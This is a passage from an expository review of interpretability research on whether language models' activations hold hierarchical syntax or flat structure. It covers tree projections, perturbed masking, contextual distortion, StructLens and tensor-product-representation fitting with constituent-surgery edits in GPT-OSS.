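| Language | Effect on hierarchical grammars | Effect on linear grammars |
|---|---|---|
| English | p < 0.001 | p = 0.73 |
| Italian | p < 0.001 | p = 0.33 |
| Japanese | p = 0.01 | p = 0.06 |

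Removing the hierarchy-selective neurons hurt judgements on hierarchical grammars more, but there was no significant difference on linear grammars. The evidence for separate mechanisms is therefore clear only for hierarchical grammars.

The hierarchy-selective neurons also mattered for sentences with invented words, such as "a wug ungos the snorfle", so they do not just respond to familiar vocabulary. But the task does not require hierarchical structure. The researchers made every incorrect sentence in the hierarchical grammars by swapping the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a". In English, a model could identify all of these with the flat rule that a sentence must not end in "a" or "the". The rule also works for the invented sentences, which keep "a" and "the". The neurons may therefore be selective for normal word order rather than nesting.

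### Layer specialisation in the Random Hierarchy Model

Researchers can know the exact tree for an artificial sequence. In *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, Liu (2025) used the Random Hierarchy Model, a grammar that replaces a starting symbol with a fixed number of symbols, then replaces each of those in the same way, repeating this for a set number of levels. With two symbols per replacement and three levels, each sequence has eight tokens.

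Liu trained small transformers and gave each layer a specialisation score, which measures how much its attention varies with the relationship between tokens in the tree. The average score followed three phases:

- In the first 5,000 training steps, it rose from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 0.6, while the networks memorised training sequences.
- Up to about 15,000 steps it stayed roughly level, while the networks began to handle new sequences of the same kind.
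- After that, the networks began to handle new combinations of rules and sequences with different symbol frequencies. The score stayed about level in networks that fill in masked tokens, but fell from about 0.6 to 0.5 in networks that predict the next token.

Liu thinks the fall reflects specialisation becoming concentrated in the first layer. On sequences with different symbol frequencies, the first layer of the next-token networks and the last layer of the masked-token networks both scored 0.51. Liu takes this as a sign that different designs can do the same kind of processing in different layers.

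Specialisation and generalisation both developed during training, but most of the rise in specialisation came before the networks could handle new combinations. Liu acknowledges that showing that one causes the other would require interventions. The score cannot distinguish a tree from a numbered sequence, because every sequence of a given length has a tree of the same shape. For example, the first two tokens always share a parent, so a layer whose attention depended only on position could get a high score.

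### Fitting a flat rival

In several of these studies, a flat structure predicts much the same result as the tree. Hewitt and Manning compared their probe with a flat chain of words, but they didn't fit the chain to the activations. The chain's score of 48.9% shows that English dependency trees are not chains, but not whether BERT's activations fit trees better than chains.

A fairer test would train two probes of the same form and size on the same activations, one to predict distance in the tree and the other to predict distance in the string. Both probes might succeed, since BERT receives each word's position as part of its input. The informative cases would then be word pairs whose two distances differ, and interventions that change one distance but not the other.

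*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found signs of both kinds of information in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probes were more likely to link words that were close together in the sentence. When adverbs separated a subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. Nouns between the subject and the verb also interfered, and on very deep structures the probes did no better than the untransformed activations. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) also found that accuracy depends on distance in the string, and that probes do worse on grammatical relations whose head words have more varied activations.

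Still, Diego-Simón and colleagues' probes found the correct links far more often than a baseline based on word order alone, so string distance can't explain everything the probes decode. String distance is also only the simplest non-hierarchical alternative. A complete comparison would include unnested chunks and labelled slots, which requires a way to compare different role schemes on the same activations.

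## Can a tree be recovered from activations without supplying one?

A probe trained on known trees can only recover the kind of tree in its training data. If a network grouped words according to a different syntax, the probe would do badly, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the activations held no tree. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) therefore searches for the tree that best fits a network's activations, without training a probe on parsed sentences.

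A tree-structured network computes a vector for "dark blue" from the vectors for "dark" and "blue" before combining the result with anything else, so "dark blue" gets the same vector in every sentence. In a transformer, a phrase's vector usually changes with the surrounding words. Murty and colleagues therefore look for the bracketing whose phrase vectors change least with context, which they call a tree projection.

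### Finding the tree

The calculation has five steps. A span here is any run of neighbouring words.

1. Run the whole sentence S through the network and add up the last-layer activations of the words in a span p. Call the result v(p, S).
2. Run the network again, but stop the words in the span from taking in information from outside it. Add up their activations again and call the result u(p).
3. Measure the distance between the two vectors, which Murty and colleagues call span contextual invariance: SCI(S, p) = d(v(p, S), u(p)). They use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. Despite the name, a *low* value means that the span is invariant.
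4. Do this for every span and enter the distances in a table, called a chart.
5. For each binary tree T, add up the distances of its spans to get SCI(S, T), and choose the tree with the smallest total.

Take "dark blue ball", with invented distances of 0.05 for "dark blue" and 0.30 for "blue ball":

| Tree | Pair it contains | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| [[dark blue] ball] | dark blue | 0.05 |
| [dark [blue ball]] | blue ball | 0.30 |

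The first tree has the better total. Both trees contain the three single words and the whole phrase, so these add the same amount to each total and can be ignored.

A small total alone doesn't show that a network is tree-like. If a network ignored context completely, every distance would be zero and every tree would fit perfectly. The tree score therefore compares the best tree with the average tree:

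tree score = average over sentences of [mean SCI(S, T) over all binary trees − smallest SCI(S, T)]

In the example the mean is (0.05 + 0.30)/2 = 0.175, so the score is 0.175 − 0.05 = 0.125. The network that ignores context scores zero.

The score is hard to interpret on its own. It can't be negative, because the smallest total is never above the average, so even random distances normally give a positive score. It also depends on the size of the distances. Doubling both distances in the example would double the score to 0.25, although their ratio would stay the same. A network can therefore get a higher score partly by using more context everywhere. The score is most useful for comparing a network with an untrained or randomised version of itself.

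Murty and colleagues approximated the search for the smallest total with an algorithm that splits the sentence where the two resulting parts have the smallest combined distance, then does the same within each part. This is faster than an exact search but can miss the tree with the smallest total, and the distances for single words no longer cancel out. In the example, the algorithm would choose [dark [blue ball]], despite its larger total, if the distance for "ball" exceeded the distance for "dark" by more than 0.25.

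### What the theorem guarantees

Murty and colleagues prove a theorem that connects these distances to tree-structured networks. Let f be the transformer and g a tree-structured network, and let L be the total distance between their vectors for all the spans in the chosen trees. Theorem 1 states that

smallest possible L ≤ sum over sentences of the smallest SCI(S, T)

where the left side allows any choice of trees and of g's parameters. The proof imagines a tree-structured network large enough to output exactly u(p) for every span. Its error is then the sum of the SCI distances, and the best tree-structured network can't do worse than that.

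If the distances are small, some tree-structured network closely imitates the transformer's vectors on those sentences. A large total does not rule out a close imitation, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, and a tree-structured network with different vectors might fit much better. The theorem also does not establish that the recovered tree is the best one. To show that, Murty and colleagues must also assume that u(p) is the best single stand-in for all the vectors that a span has in different sentences. They found that this was approximately true on two of their three datasets.

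The imitating network also doesn't need a simple rule for combining parts. It can be large enough to memorise a separate vector for each span, and we would then learn little about how the transformer handles new phrases. The theorem is compatible with flat structure too. If a network only adds fixed word vectors, all the distances are zero, and addition fits every bracketing equally well.

The proof requires u(p) to be free of context, which means blocking outside information from the first layer onwards. In their experiments, Murty and colleagues tuned the layer at which blocking starts, because a later start often gave better trees. With a later start, u(p) still contains some context, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

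### Results from small transformers

Murty and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on COGS, GeoQuery and a version of PCFG SET with the commas removed, so the network has to infer where each argument ends. They examined eight encoders (the part of a transformer that reads the input), with two to six layers. The tree score rose during training in seven of them. On COGS and PCFG SET, the recovered trees also moved closer to the reference syntax.

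A supervised probe's accuracy levelled off after about 4,000 training steps on COGS and 50,000 on PCFG SET, while the tree projections continued to improve. On PCFG SET, the projections were more accurate than the probe's trees, although the probe had been trained on reference parses.

To test the recovered brackets, the researchers added noise to one word's input vector and measured how much another word's activation changed. In six of eight models, the change was larger when both words were in the same recovered constituent than when they were equally far apart but in different ones. With random trees, there was little difference. This is good evidence that the brackets reflect how information moves between words, and not just that nearby words affect each other more, since the distances were matched. However, unnested chunks would produce the same result.

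The researchers then asked whether tree scores predicted compositional generalisation. They trained the four-layer encoder five times on COGS and on GeoQuery and saved it repeatedly during training. On both datasets, accuracy on new combinations correlated more strongly with the tree score, and with how well the recovered trees matched the reference trees, than with accuracy on familiar kinds of input. They left out PCFG SET because accuracy on familiar inputs already predicted generalisation perfectly there.

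These correlations are suggestive, but many properties of a network increase together during training, as Murty and colleagues acknowledge for COGS. Bruns's flat program shows that a network could also have improved on COGS without relying on nesting.

Training five encoders only to fill in masked words on COGS and GeoQuery made only some of them more tree-like, and it didn't bring the trees recovered from their activations closer to the reference syntax in any of them. The training sets were small, with about 24,000 sentences for COGS and 434 for GeoQuery, so this result is weak evidence about language models trained on billions of words.

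In their 2023 study of English questions and tense, Murty and colleagues applied the same measure to transformers of different depths. The depth that generalised best also had the highest tree score. Weight size and attention sparsity did not identify that depth, because both were greatest in networks that failed to generalise. But the recovered trees came close to the reference syntax in all the networks, including those that never learned the hierarchical rule. A plausible tree is therefore weak evidence that a network uses that tree to form questions.

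### Baselines for recovered trees

A method that always outputs a binary tree will sometimes output the right one by luck. The number of possible trees grows quickly with the length of the sentence:

| Words | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary bracketings | 2 | 5 | 14 | 42 | 429 |

A randomly guessed binary tree is right half the time for a three-word sentence, but only once in 42 times for a six-word sentence. Kemal and Lieck (2026), in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, calculated exact baselines for a small artificial grammar in which many sentences have several valid trees. Between three words and eight, the share of trees that were valid fell from 50% to 2.7% for random trees, and from 100% to 8% for trees that always branch to the right. An average over short and long sentences can hide how much these baselines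 depend on length.

Researchers usually give partial credit for a tree, using a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × brackets in both trees / (brackets in the recovered tree + brackets in the reference tree)

English sentences mostly branch to the right, so a parser can do quite well by ignoring the words and always branching right. On the standard English test set, *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022) gives an F1 of 39.8% for right-branching trees, 24.5% for balanced trees, 18.4% for random trees and 9.0% for left-branching trees. Beating random trees is therefore not enough to show that a method has recovered syntactic structure from activations.

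Murty and colleagues compared their tree projections with three of these baselines:

| Trees | COGS | PCFG SET without commas | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projections | 75.6% | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| Right-branching | 75.2% | 58.1% | 69.7% |
| Random | 44.9% | 26.8% | 41.0% |
| Left-branching | 30.2% | 17.9% | 26.0% |

The projections beat random trees on all three datasets, but they barely beat right-branching trees on COGS and did much worse than them on the other two. This doesn't refute the claim that the encoders are tree-like, since a network might use a syntax of its own. But if a poor match with the reference trees doesn't count against the method, a good match is weaker evidence for it, especially when a fixed shape matches almost as well.

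Murty and colleagues started blocking at the layer that gave trees closest to the reference parses, and they also used reference parses to choose which saved version of each network to report. In *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) found that using just 15 parsed sentences to choose settings raised one supposedly unsupervised parser from 39.0% to 51.5%, although three others gained at most about two points. An ordinary parser given 55 parsed sentences beat all four. A small encoder offers only a few possible settings, so the benefit to tree projections was probably limited, but the recovered trees were not entirely independent of the reference parses.

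Results can also vary between training runs. Kemal and Lieck trained a network that compresses a sentence into a single vector by repeatedly merging neighbours. The share of valid trees ranged from 1% to 100% depending only on the random seed. Their network learns to build trees, whereas a tree projection looks for one in an existing network, but it is probably worth testing several seeds in both cases.

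### Perturbed masking

Other researchers have recovered trees by perturbing the input. In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured how much each word in a sentence affects BERT's representation of every other word. They masked word i and recorded the activation at its position, then masked word j as well and recorded the activation at i again. The distance between the two activations is the impact of j on i. They then split the sentence so that words had a large impact on others in the same part and little on those in different parts, and kept splitting until only single words remained.

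On the standard English test set this gave an F1 of 42.1%, slightly above the 39.8% for right-branching trees. It found 45% of noun phrases, compared with 25% for right-branching trees, but only 47% of verb phrases, compared with 72%. Wu and colleagues also built dependency trees from the same impacts, and 41.7% of the links were correct, compared with 35.0% for linking each word to its neighbour in one fixed direction and 10.2% for a BERT with random weights. They conclude that most of the relations they recovered were simple and local.

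Even the small advantage over right-branching trees may come partly from the way the algorithm splits. At each step it picks a word k and forms

[words before k] [k [words after k]]

so it attaches k to everything on its right. In a three-word phrase, two of the three choices for k lead to the right-branching tree. Some trees are impossible, such as [[the dog] [[barked loudly] today]], because after "the dog" the algorithm has to attach "barked" to "loudly today". Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, had already found that a similar algorithm could produce only a fraction of all trees and strongly favoured right-branching ones.

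Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, measured this bias by replacing the impacts with random numbers. The algorithm scored 26.1% on English, compared with 18.3% for random trees, and 15.4% on English with the word order reversed. They then trained one BERT on ordinary English and another on reversed English. An unbiased method should do about equally well on both, but perturbed masking scored 35.8% on the first, the same as right-branching trees in their evaluation, and 19.5% on the second.

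The same researchers found that bias can also come from the network's design. They combined random attention weights with an unbiased algorithm and let each word attend only to earlier words, as in most current language models. This gave 20.4% on English and 13.2% on reversed English. Studies that extract trees from the attention of a left-to-right model should therefore run both the random and the reversed test.

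### Contextual distortion

Li and Lu (2023), in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*, based their disturbances on tests that linguists use to identify constituents. For the span "a film" in "they watched a film this afternoon", they make three kinds of change:

- Replace "a film" with a single mask and measure how much the activations of the surrounding words change.
- Mask everything except "a film" and measure how much its own activations change.
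- Move "a film" to the beginning or end of the sentence and measure the changes in all the words.

If a span is a constituent, these changes should be small. Li and Lu average them and use a chart to find the binary tree with the smallest total. Their search is exact and treats left and right alike, unlike the algorithm used for tree projections.

With BERT, the F1 was 49.0%, about nine points above right-branching trees, a clearer advantage than perturbed masking had. Li and Lu used parsed sentences to choose the best layer, which was the only setting they had to choose. The recovered trees included 65% of noun phrases and 74% of prepositional phrases, but only 39% of verb phrases, far fewer than right-branching trees do. This may be because a verb phrase depends more on its context. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (2026) lists contextual distortion among recent ways of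 extracting structure from pretrained representations, and notes that most unsupervised parsers produce only brackets, without labelling the type of phrase.

Li and Lu found that long spans tend to change less than short ones whether or not they are constituents, so they compare each span only with others of the same length. Murty and colleagues made no such adjustment when choosing a tree. If their distances also tend to be smaller for longer spans, tree projections will favour trees with long spans. For four words, [a [b [c d]]] contains a three-word span and a two-word span, whereas [[a b] [c d]] contains two two-word spans, so the first tree could be chosen because of span length alone.

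### StructLens

*StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) compares the activations of different tokens in the same layer, without disturbing the input. It links each token except the first to the earlier token whose activation is closest to its own. Each of these tokens therefore has exactly one parent, and all links go backwards, so the result is always a tree, even for random activations. A token can have any number of children, so the tree can be a chain, if each token is closest to the one just before it, or a star, if all tokens are closest to the first.

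To describe a tree's shape, Sakajo and colleagues take all groups of, say, four tokens that are connected in the tree and calculate the share whose tokens are also consecutive in the text. This share is 100% in a chain and 5% in a star with seven tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from the early layers to the middle ones and then fell. It was lower when the researchers shuffled the text. In OLMo 2 7B, short connected runs of tokens appeared early in pretraining and longer runs later.

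Sakajo and colleagues interpret this as local organisation, and the shuffling test supports this interpretation. But the measure is highest for a chain, which is a flat sequence by Uddén and colleagues' definition. The peak in the middle layers could therefore mean that activations there follow the order of the text more closely, not that they form phrases within phrases. Sakajo and colleagues did not compare the runs with linguistic chunks.

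None of these methods can return "no tree":

| Method | What it measures | What it returns | Closest result to "no tree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projections | Change in a span's vector when its context is removed | Binary tree and tree score | A score of zero |
| Perturbed masking | Effect of masking one word on another | Binary tree or dependency tree | None built in |
| Contextual distortion | Change when a span is replaced, isolated or moved | Binary tree | None built in |
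| StructLens | Distance between tokens' activations | One parent for each token | A chain or a star |

The raw measurements sometimes show a flat grouping that the algorithm then discards. In one sentence about social media on Capitol Hill, Wu and colleagues found that the words formed four neighbouring chunks, and that the middle two also affected each other fairly strongly. The splitting algorithm still has to divide every chunk down to single words.

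### Allowing a flat answer

A flat network can also have a high tree score. Suppose a network represents six words as two unnested chunks, (a b c) (d e f). Both chunks have a distance of 0.05, and all other groups of two to five words have a distance of 0.30. Every binary tree over six words has four spans besides the single words and the whole sentence. The best trees contain both chunks and two pairs that the network doesn't represent as chunks, for a total of 0.70. Each chunk occurs in 10 of the 42 possible trees, so the average total is about 1.08 and the tree score is 1.08 − 0.70 = 0.38. Four trees tie for first place because the distances don't determine how to divide each chunk.

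One remedy is to allow nodes with more than two branches. *Tree-Averaging Algorithms for Ensemble-Based Unsupervised Discontinuous Constituency Parsing* (Shayegh, Wen and Mou, 2024) does this when combining the outputs of several parsers, including a bracket only if enough parsers agree on it. On a Dutch dataset, this removed 460 wrong brackets compared with a binary version, along with 71 correct ones. However, the paper averages binary trees from trained parsers rather than distances between activations, and it doesn't test whether a flat structure fits better than a nested one.

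A version for activations remains a proposal. It can't simply choose the smallest total, because distances are never negative, so removing brackets never increases the total. With no brackets at all, nothing would remain except the single words and the whole sentence, and this structure would always win or tie. Each bracket therefore needs a credit that it can lose:

gain(p) = typical distance for spans of p's length − SCI(S, p)

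One could estimate the typical distance from randomly chosen spans in the same network. One would then compare the total gain of the best nested set of brackets with that of the best flat segmentation, in which no bracket contains another.

In the six-word example, suppose the typical distance is 0.20. Each chunk gains 0.15, and any other bracket loses 0.10. The best nested set and the best flat segmentation are both (a b c) (d e f), with a gain of 0.30, so the example gives no evidence of nesting. If "a b" also had a distance of 0.05, adding it inside the first chunk would raise the nested gain to 0.45, while the best flat gain would stay at 0.30.

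The nested search can never do worse than the flat one, because it includes every flat segmentation as an option, and with noisy distances it will often do slightly better by chance. A fair comparison would choose the brackets using one set of contexts for each phrase and measure their gains in another. Running the test on small networks known to have flat structure, and on shuffled distances, would also show how often it finds nesting that isn't there.

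Even this version would miss some structures. It considers only neighbouring words, so it could not group "wake" with "up" in "Wake your friend up", an example that Shayegh and colleagues use for a constituent with a gap. Labelled slots are a harder problem. If a network marks "the dog" as subject in one sentence and object in another, the phrase's vector has to change with its context. The distance would then be large even if the network represents "the dog" as a unit, and would not show which slot the phrase fills.

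## How can flat and hierarchical structures be compared on the same activations?

A fair comparison would fit flat and hierarchical structures to the same activations with the same kind of model. Tensor product representations (TPRs) make this possible because one formula can represent sets, sequences, labelled slots and trees. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced them around 1990 to show how a network could store symbolic structures as vectors.

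### Storing an arrangement in a vector

A TPR divides a structure into fillers and roles. In "dog bites man", "dog" fills the role of subject and "man" the role of object. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r, and the representation of the whole is

W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and arranges the results in a table. Σ adds the tables for all filler-role pairs. W and b turn the sum into a vector of the right size and also allow for networks that store the same structure in stretched or rotated coordinates.

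Suppose that "dog" is (1, 2), "man" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Ignoring the verb, W and b, and using semicolons to separate the rows of each table, we get:

| Sentence | Subject | Object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (1, 1; 2, 2) | (3, −3; 1, −1) | (4, −2; 3, 1) |
| Man bites dog | (3, 3; 1, 1) | (1, −1; 2, −2) | (4, 2; 3, −1) |

Adding the word vectors alone would give (4, 3) for both sentences, but the two sums in the table differ. One can also recover the words from these sums. For the first sentence, half the sum of the two columns is (1, 2), which is "dog", and half their difference is (3, 1), which is "man". Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If all roles had the same vector, the formula would reduce to additive composition.

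Once someone has chosen the roles, the formula is quite restrictive. Replacing one filler must change the vector by the same amount whatever the other fillers are. For number sequences with left-to-right roles, this means for example that

v(2 1 7) − v(3 1 0) + v(3 5 0) = v(2 5 7)

where v is the vector for a sequence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, checked equations like this in small recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse sequences. The left side was closer to the correct sequence's vector than to any other candidate 99.2% of the time. Nothing in the design of these networks forces them to behave this way, so a good fit is informative.

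### Fitting a TPR to a network

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, look for TPRs with a method called DISCOVER:

1. Choose a role scheme, which assigns a role to every element of an input.
2. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the TPRs are as close as possible to the network's activations. The network itself doesn't change.
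3. On new inputs, put the TPR in place of the activation and let the rest of the network run.
4. Count how often the network still produces a completely correct output.

A probe can ignore most of an activation, whereas DISCOVER uses a proposed structure to build a substitute for the whole activation. It then runs the rest of the network on the substitute to test whether it works in place of the original.

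Here is how different role schemes would treat "second blue ball":

| Role scheme | second | blue | ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right-to-left | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bidirectional | 1 from left, 3 from right | 2 from left, 2 from right | 3 from left, 1 from right |
| Neighbours | start, blue | second, ball | blue, end |
| Predecessor | start | second | blue |
| Alphabetical | 3 | 2 | 1 |
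| Bag of words | present | present | present |
| Tree [second [blue ball]] | left | right, left | right, right |
| Tree [[second blue] ball] | left, left | left, right | right |

The alphabetical and right-to-left roles happen to coincide here. Likewise, if every phrase in a dataset had the shape [second [blue ball]], the tree roles would be the left-to-right roles under other names, so the dataset couldn't be used to distinguish the two schemes.

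*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018), which introduced DISCOVER, included a useful check of whether the method could find a tree if a network had one. McCoy and colleagues trained several kinds of recurrent network to reproduce sequences of digits. One kind received a tree with every sequence and combined the digits in the order the tree specified. Tree roles fitted this network well, and no other scheme did. For a network that read from left to right, bidirectional roles preserved over 99% of the outputs, left-to-right roles 87% and right-to-left roles 11%. None of the schemes fitted a network that read in both directions, so the method can also fail to find any structure.

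### Small networks

McCoy, Soulos and their co-authors trained multilayer perceptrons, recurrent networks, ordinary transformers and "bottleneck" transformers on lists of one to six letters. A bottleneck transformer must compress the entire list into a single activation before producing the answer. The researchers trained ten networks of each kind on each task.

| Task | Output for Q M Z V R | One-way scheme that usually fits better | Bag of words |
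|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Q M Z V R | Left-to-right | Poor |
| Reverse | R V Z M Q | Right-to-left | Poor |
| Interleave | Q R M V Z | Neither fits well in most networks | Poor |
| Sort | M Q R V Z | Not the relevant comparison | At least reasonable |

On the first three tasks, bidirectional roles averaged above 99% accuracy for every combination of network and task except the reversing bottleneck transformer, where they averaged 97.3%. They did well partly by design, because a bidirectional role contains both one-way positions. The variation between the one-way schemes is more interesting because it shows that the best flat structure depends on what a network has learned to do.

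The sorting result supports the same conclusion. Sorting doesn't depend on the order of the input, and an unordered bag of words preserved a good share of the outputs. But bidirectional roles did better in most kinds of network. The best scheme was alphabetical for two kinds and neighbours for the other two, with accuracies between 87% and 98%. The sorting networks therefore seem to have kept some information about input order that the task doesn't require.

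Schemes with more roles have more adjustable parameters, which could give them an unfair advantage. But on the three order-sensitive tasks, the bidirectional scheme always did better than the neighbour scheme, even though it had only 21 roles for these lists and the neighbour scheme had 729.

### The full stop in seven language models

In a large language model, it isn't obvious which token's activation contains the structure of a sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the activation at the full stop because it is the first that can include information about the complete sentence. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS 20B, at five layers each.

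They first trained a separate six-layer transformer to reconstruct a sentence from the activation at its full stop.

The reader reconstructed every sentence of the form "The spy helped the poet". It usually got more than 85% of word lists and more than half of the more varied sentences exactly right. The researchers then fitted TPRs to the same activations and fed them to the reader in place of the activations.

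| Inputs | Role schemes compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of three to five nouns | Bidirectional, predecessor, bag of words | Bidirectional roles did about as well as the real activations and much better than predecessor roles |
| "The spy helped the poet" | Subject, verb and object | Perfect |
| Sentences with varied syntax | Bidirectional, syntactic, bag of words | Bidirectional roles did much better than syntactic ones |

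Only the last row compares linear order with syntax, because in a fixed sentence pattern the subject is always the second word. The varied sentences include passives, relative clauses and pairs of clauses, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". A word's syntactic role is its path through the dependency tree, for example "adjective of the subject of the main verb".

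The reader had to write out the words in order, which might have favoured linear roles. So the researchers trained new readers to produce a bracketed tree or a dependency tree instead, and bidirectional roles still fitted best. This is good evidence that the full stop mainly stores a numbered sequence, at least compared with this syntactic scheme. The researchers did not try positions in a tree of phrases, and their grammar never nested one relative clause inside another.

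With the varied sentences, the readers often did better on the TPRs than on the activations. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 71% on the activations and 96% on the TPRs. McCoy and colleagues argue that the activations contain a noisy version of the structure and the TPR a clean one. This seems plausible, but the TPR also starts from the correct words and positions, so it can supply information that the activation has lost. The 96% therefore shows that the reader can use the TPR's format, but it doesn't measure how much information about the sentence is stored at the full stop.

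TPRs also fit the activations less closely than one would expect from the accuracy. For simple subject-verb-object sentences, Zhang and McCoy report that TPRs explained over 60% of the variation in three language models' activations at the full stop, compared with over 90% in models designed to produce sentence vectors. So a substantial part of a language model's activation may have some other structure.

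### GPT-OSS on six tasks

In the full-stop experiments, a separately trained network reads the structure, so they don't show that a language model uses it. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-OSS's own activations while it carried out six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, turning active sentences into passives, tense reinflection and question formation. They replaced the activations of every input token that could differ between examples, at all 25 layers, and GPT-OSS then wrote its answer from the substitutes.

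They compared five role schemes. The table shows what each one assumes about the activation of "helped" in "The spy helped the poet".

| Role scheme | Contents of the activation |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | The, spy and helped, all with the same role |
| Bidirectional, own word only | Helped, in third position |
| Bidirectional, all words so far | The, spy and helped, each with its position |
| Task-specific, own word only | Helped, as the verb |
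| Task-specific, all words so far | The, as the subject's determiner seen from the verb; spy, as the subject noun seen from the verb; helped, as the verb itself |

In the last scheme, a role combines the positions of two words, so "spy" has one role in the activation of "helped" and another in the activation of "poet". For Python programs, a position might be "second element of the list y". For arithmetic, a position specifies which number a digit belongs to, whether that number is negative, and which operators come before it.

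The last scheme gave the best result on all six tasks. Its accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below that of GPT-OSS, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Its advantage over bidirectional roles was small on the three language tasks. It also had more roles than the bidirectional scheme in five of the six tasks, but the number of roles can't explain all of its advantage. In syllogisms it had fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956). In the Python task, even the task-specific scheme that covered only a token's own word, with 99 roles, slightly outperformed the bidirectional scheme, with 1,329.

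### Editing one part of a representation

If an activation is a sum of filler-role pairs, it should be possible to change one pair and leave the rest alone. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, introduced this kind of causal intervention and called it constituent surgery. To turn the list Q M Z into Q M U, for example, one subtracts the fitted vector for "Z in third place" and adds the one for "U in third place":

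activation(Q M Z) − W(f_Z ⊗ r_3) + W(f_U ⊗ r_3) ≈ activation(Q M U)

McCoy and colleagues made 31 types of edit to GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each type. On average, 90.3% of the edits produced the intended answer. For example, replacing the 3 in "−2 + 3 * −4" with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time.

Other edits kept the word but changed its role. The researchers could make GPT-OSS treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if it had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the tense task, such moves worked 98.0% of the time for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. Moving a relative clause sometimes also required a verb to change from singular to plural, and the model made that change.

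Editing only a word's own activation, and not its traces in later tokens, worked almost as well as editing both for replacing the word, but much less well for changing its role. GPT-OSS thus seems to store a word's identity mostly in the word's own activation and its structural position across many tokens.

### Do the edits change syntax or only word order?

Since bidirectional roles also fitted the language tasks fairly well, the edits might simply have been changing word positions. To test this, McCoy and colleagues made pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two positions in the string but between different places in the syntax:

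- "The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian".

In both cases "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place. If only word order mattered, the edit made for one sentence would also work on the other. The table shows the accuracy ranges for edits that matched the sentence's syntax and for edits that matched only the linear movement.

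| Task and modifier in the sentence | Syntax matches | Only linear movement matches |
|---|---|---|
| Passives, prepositional phrase | 94–100% | 0–3% |
| Tense, prepositional phrase | 100% | 0–7% |
| Passives, relative clause | 99–100% | 0–53% |
| Tense, relative clause | 98–100% | 4–61% |

The result for prepositional phrases is very clear, and linear position alone can't explain it. For relative clauses, some mismatched edits worked about half the time, which suggests that linear position still has some influence or that the two syntactic roles have similar vectors. The experiment did not include question formation.

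The test distinguishes syntax from word order, but not a tree from labelled slots. A flat record with one slot for "adjective of the object" and another for "adjective of the noun in the subject's prepositional phrase" would produce the same results.

### New pairs of fillers and roles

A good fit might also come from a network that has an unrelated vector for every combination, such as one for "dog as subject" and another for "dog as object", and no general way of combining words with roles. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting the TPR, then tested it on inputs that contained those pairs. For example, the fit might include "scientist" as an object and other nouns as subjects, but never "scientist" as a subject.

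They compared the results with a demanding baseline. Take the list A M C D Q W, and suppose that the fit never included A, C or D in these positions. Someone who knows which letters are present, and where M, Q and W go, still has to put three letters into three empty places. There are 3! = 6 ways to do this, so a guess succeeds one time in six. With n withheld pairs, the baseline is

1/n!

which is 50% for two pairs, about 17% for three and about 4% for four.

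The TPRs clearly beat this baseline for larger numbers of withheld pairs in nearly all the letter networks (except the ordinary transformers that interleaved letters), in all seven language models at the full stop (apart from the first layer in some cases), and in five of the six GPT-OSS tasks (all but arithmetic). The test was also run on two artificial networks with known structure. One combined fillers and roles systematically, and the other had a random vector for every pair. DISCOVER fitted both networks when it had seen all the pairs, but it handled withheld pairs only in the systematic one. A good fit on pairs it has already seen is therefore not enough to show that a network combines fillers and roles systematically.

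The test depended heavily on a penalty that discouraged the TPR from using more dimensions than it needed. Without it, a large TPR can memorise each pair separately. In the three language models used to set the penalty's strength, accuracy with five withheld pairs was zero without the penalty and 86 to 90% with it. The researchers set the strength on different withheld pairs from those in the final test, so this doesn't undermine the result.

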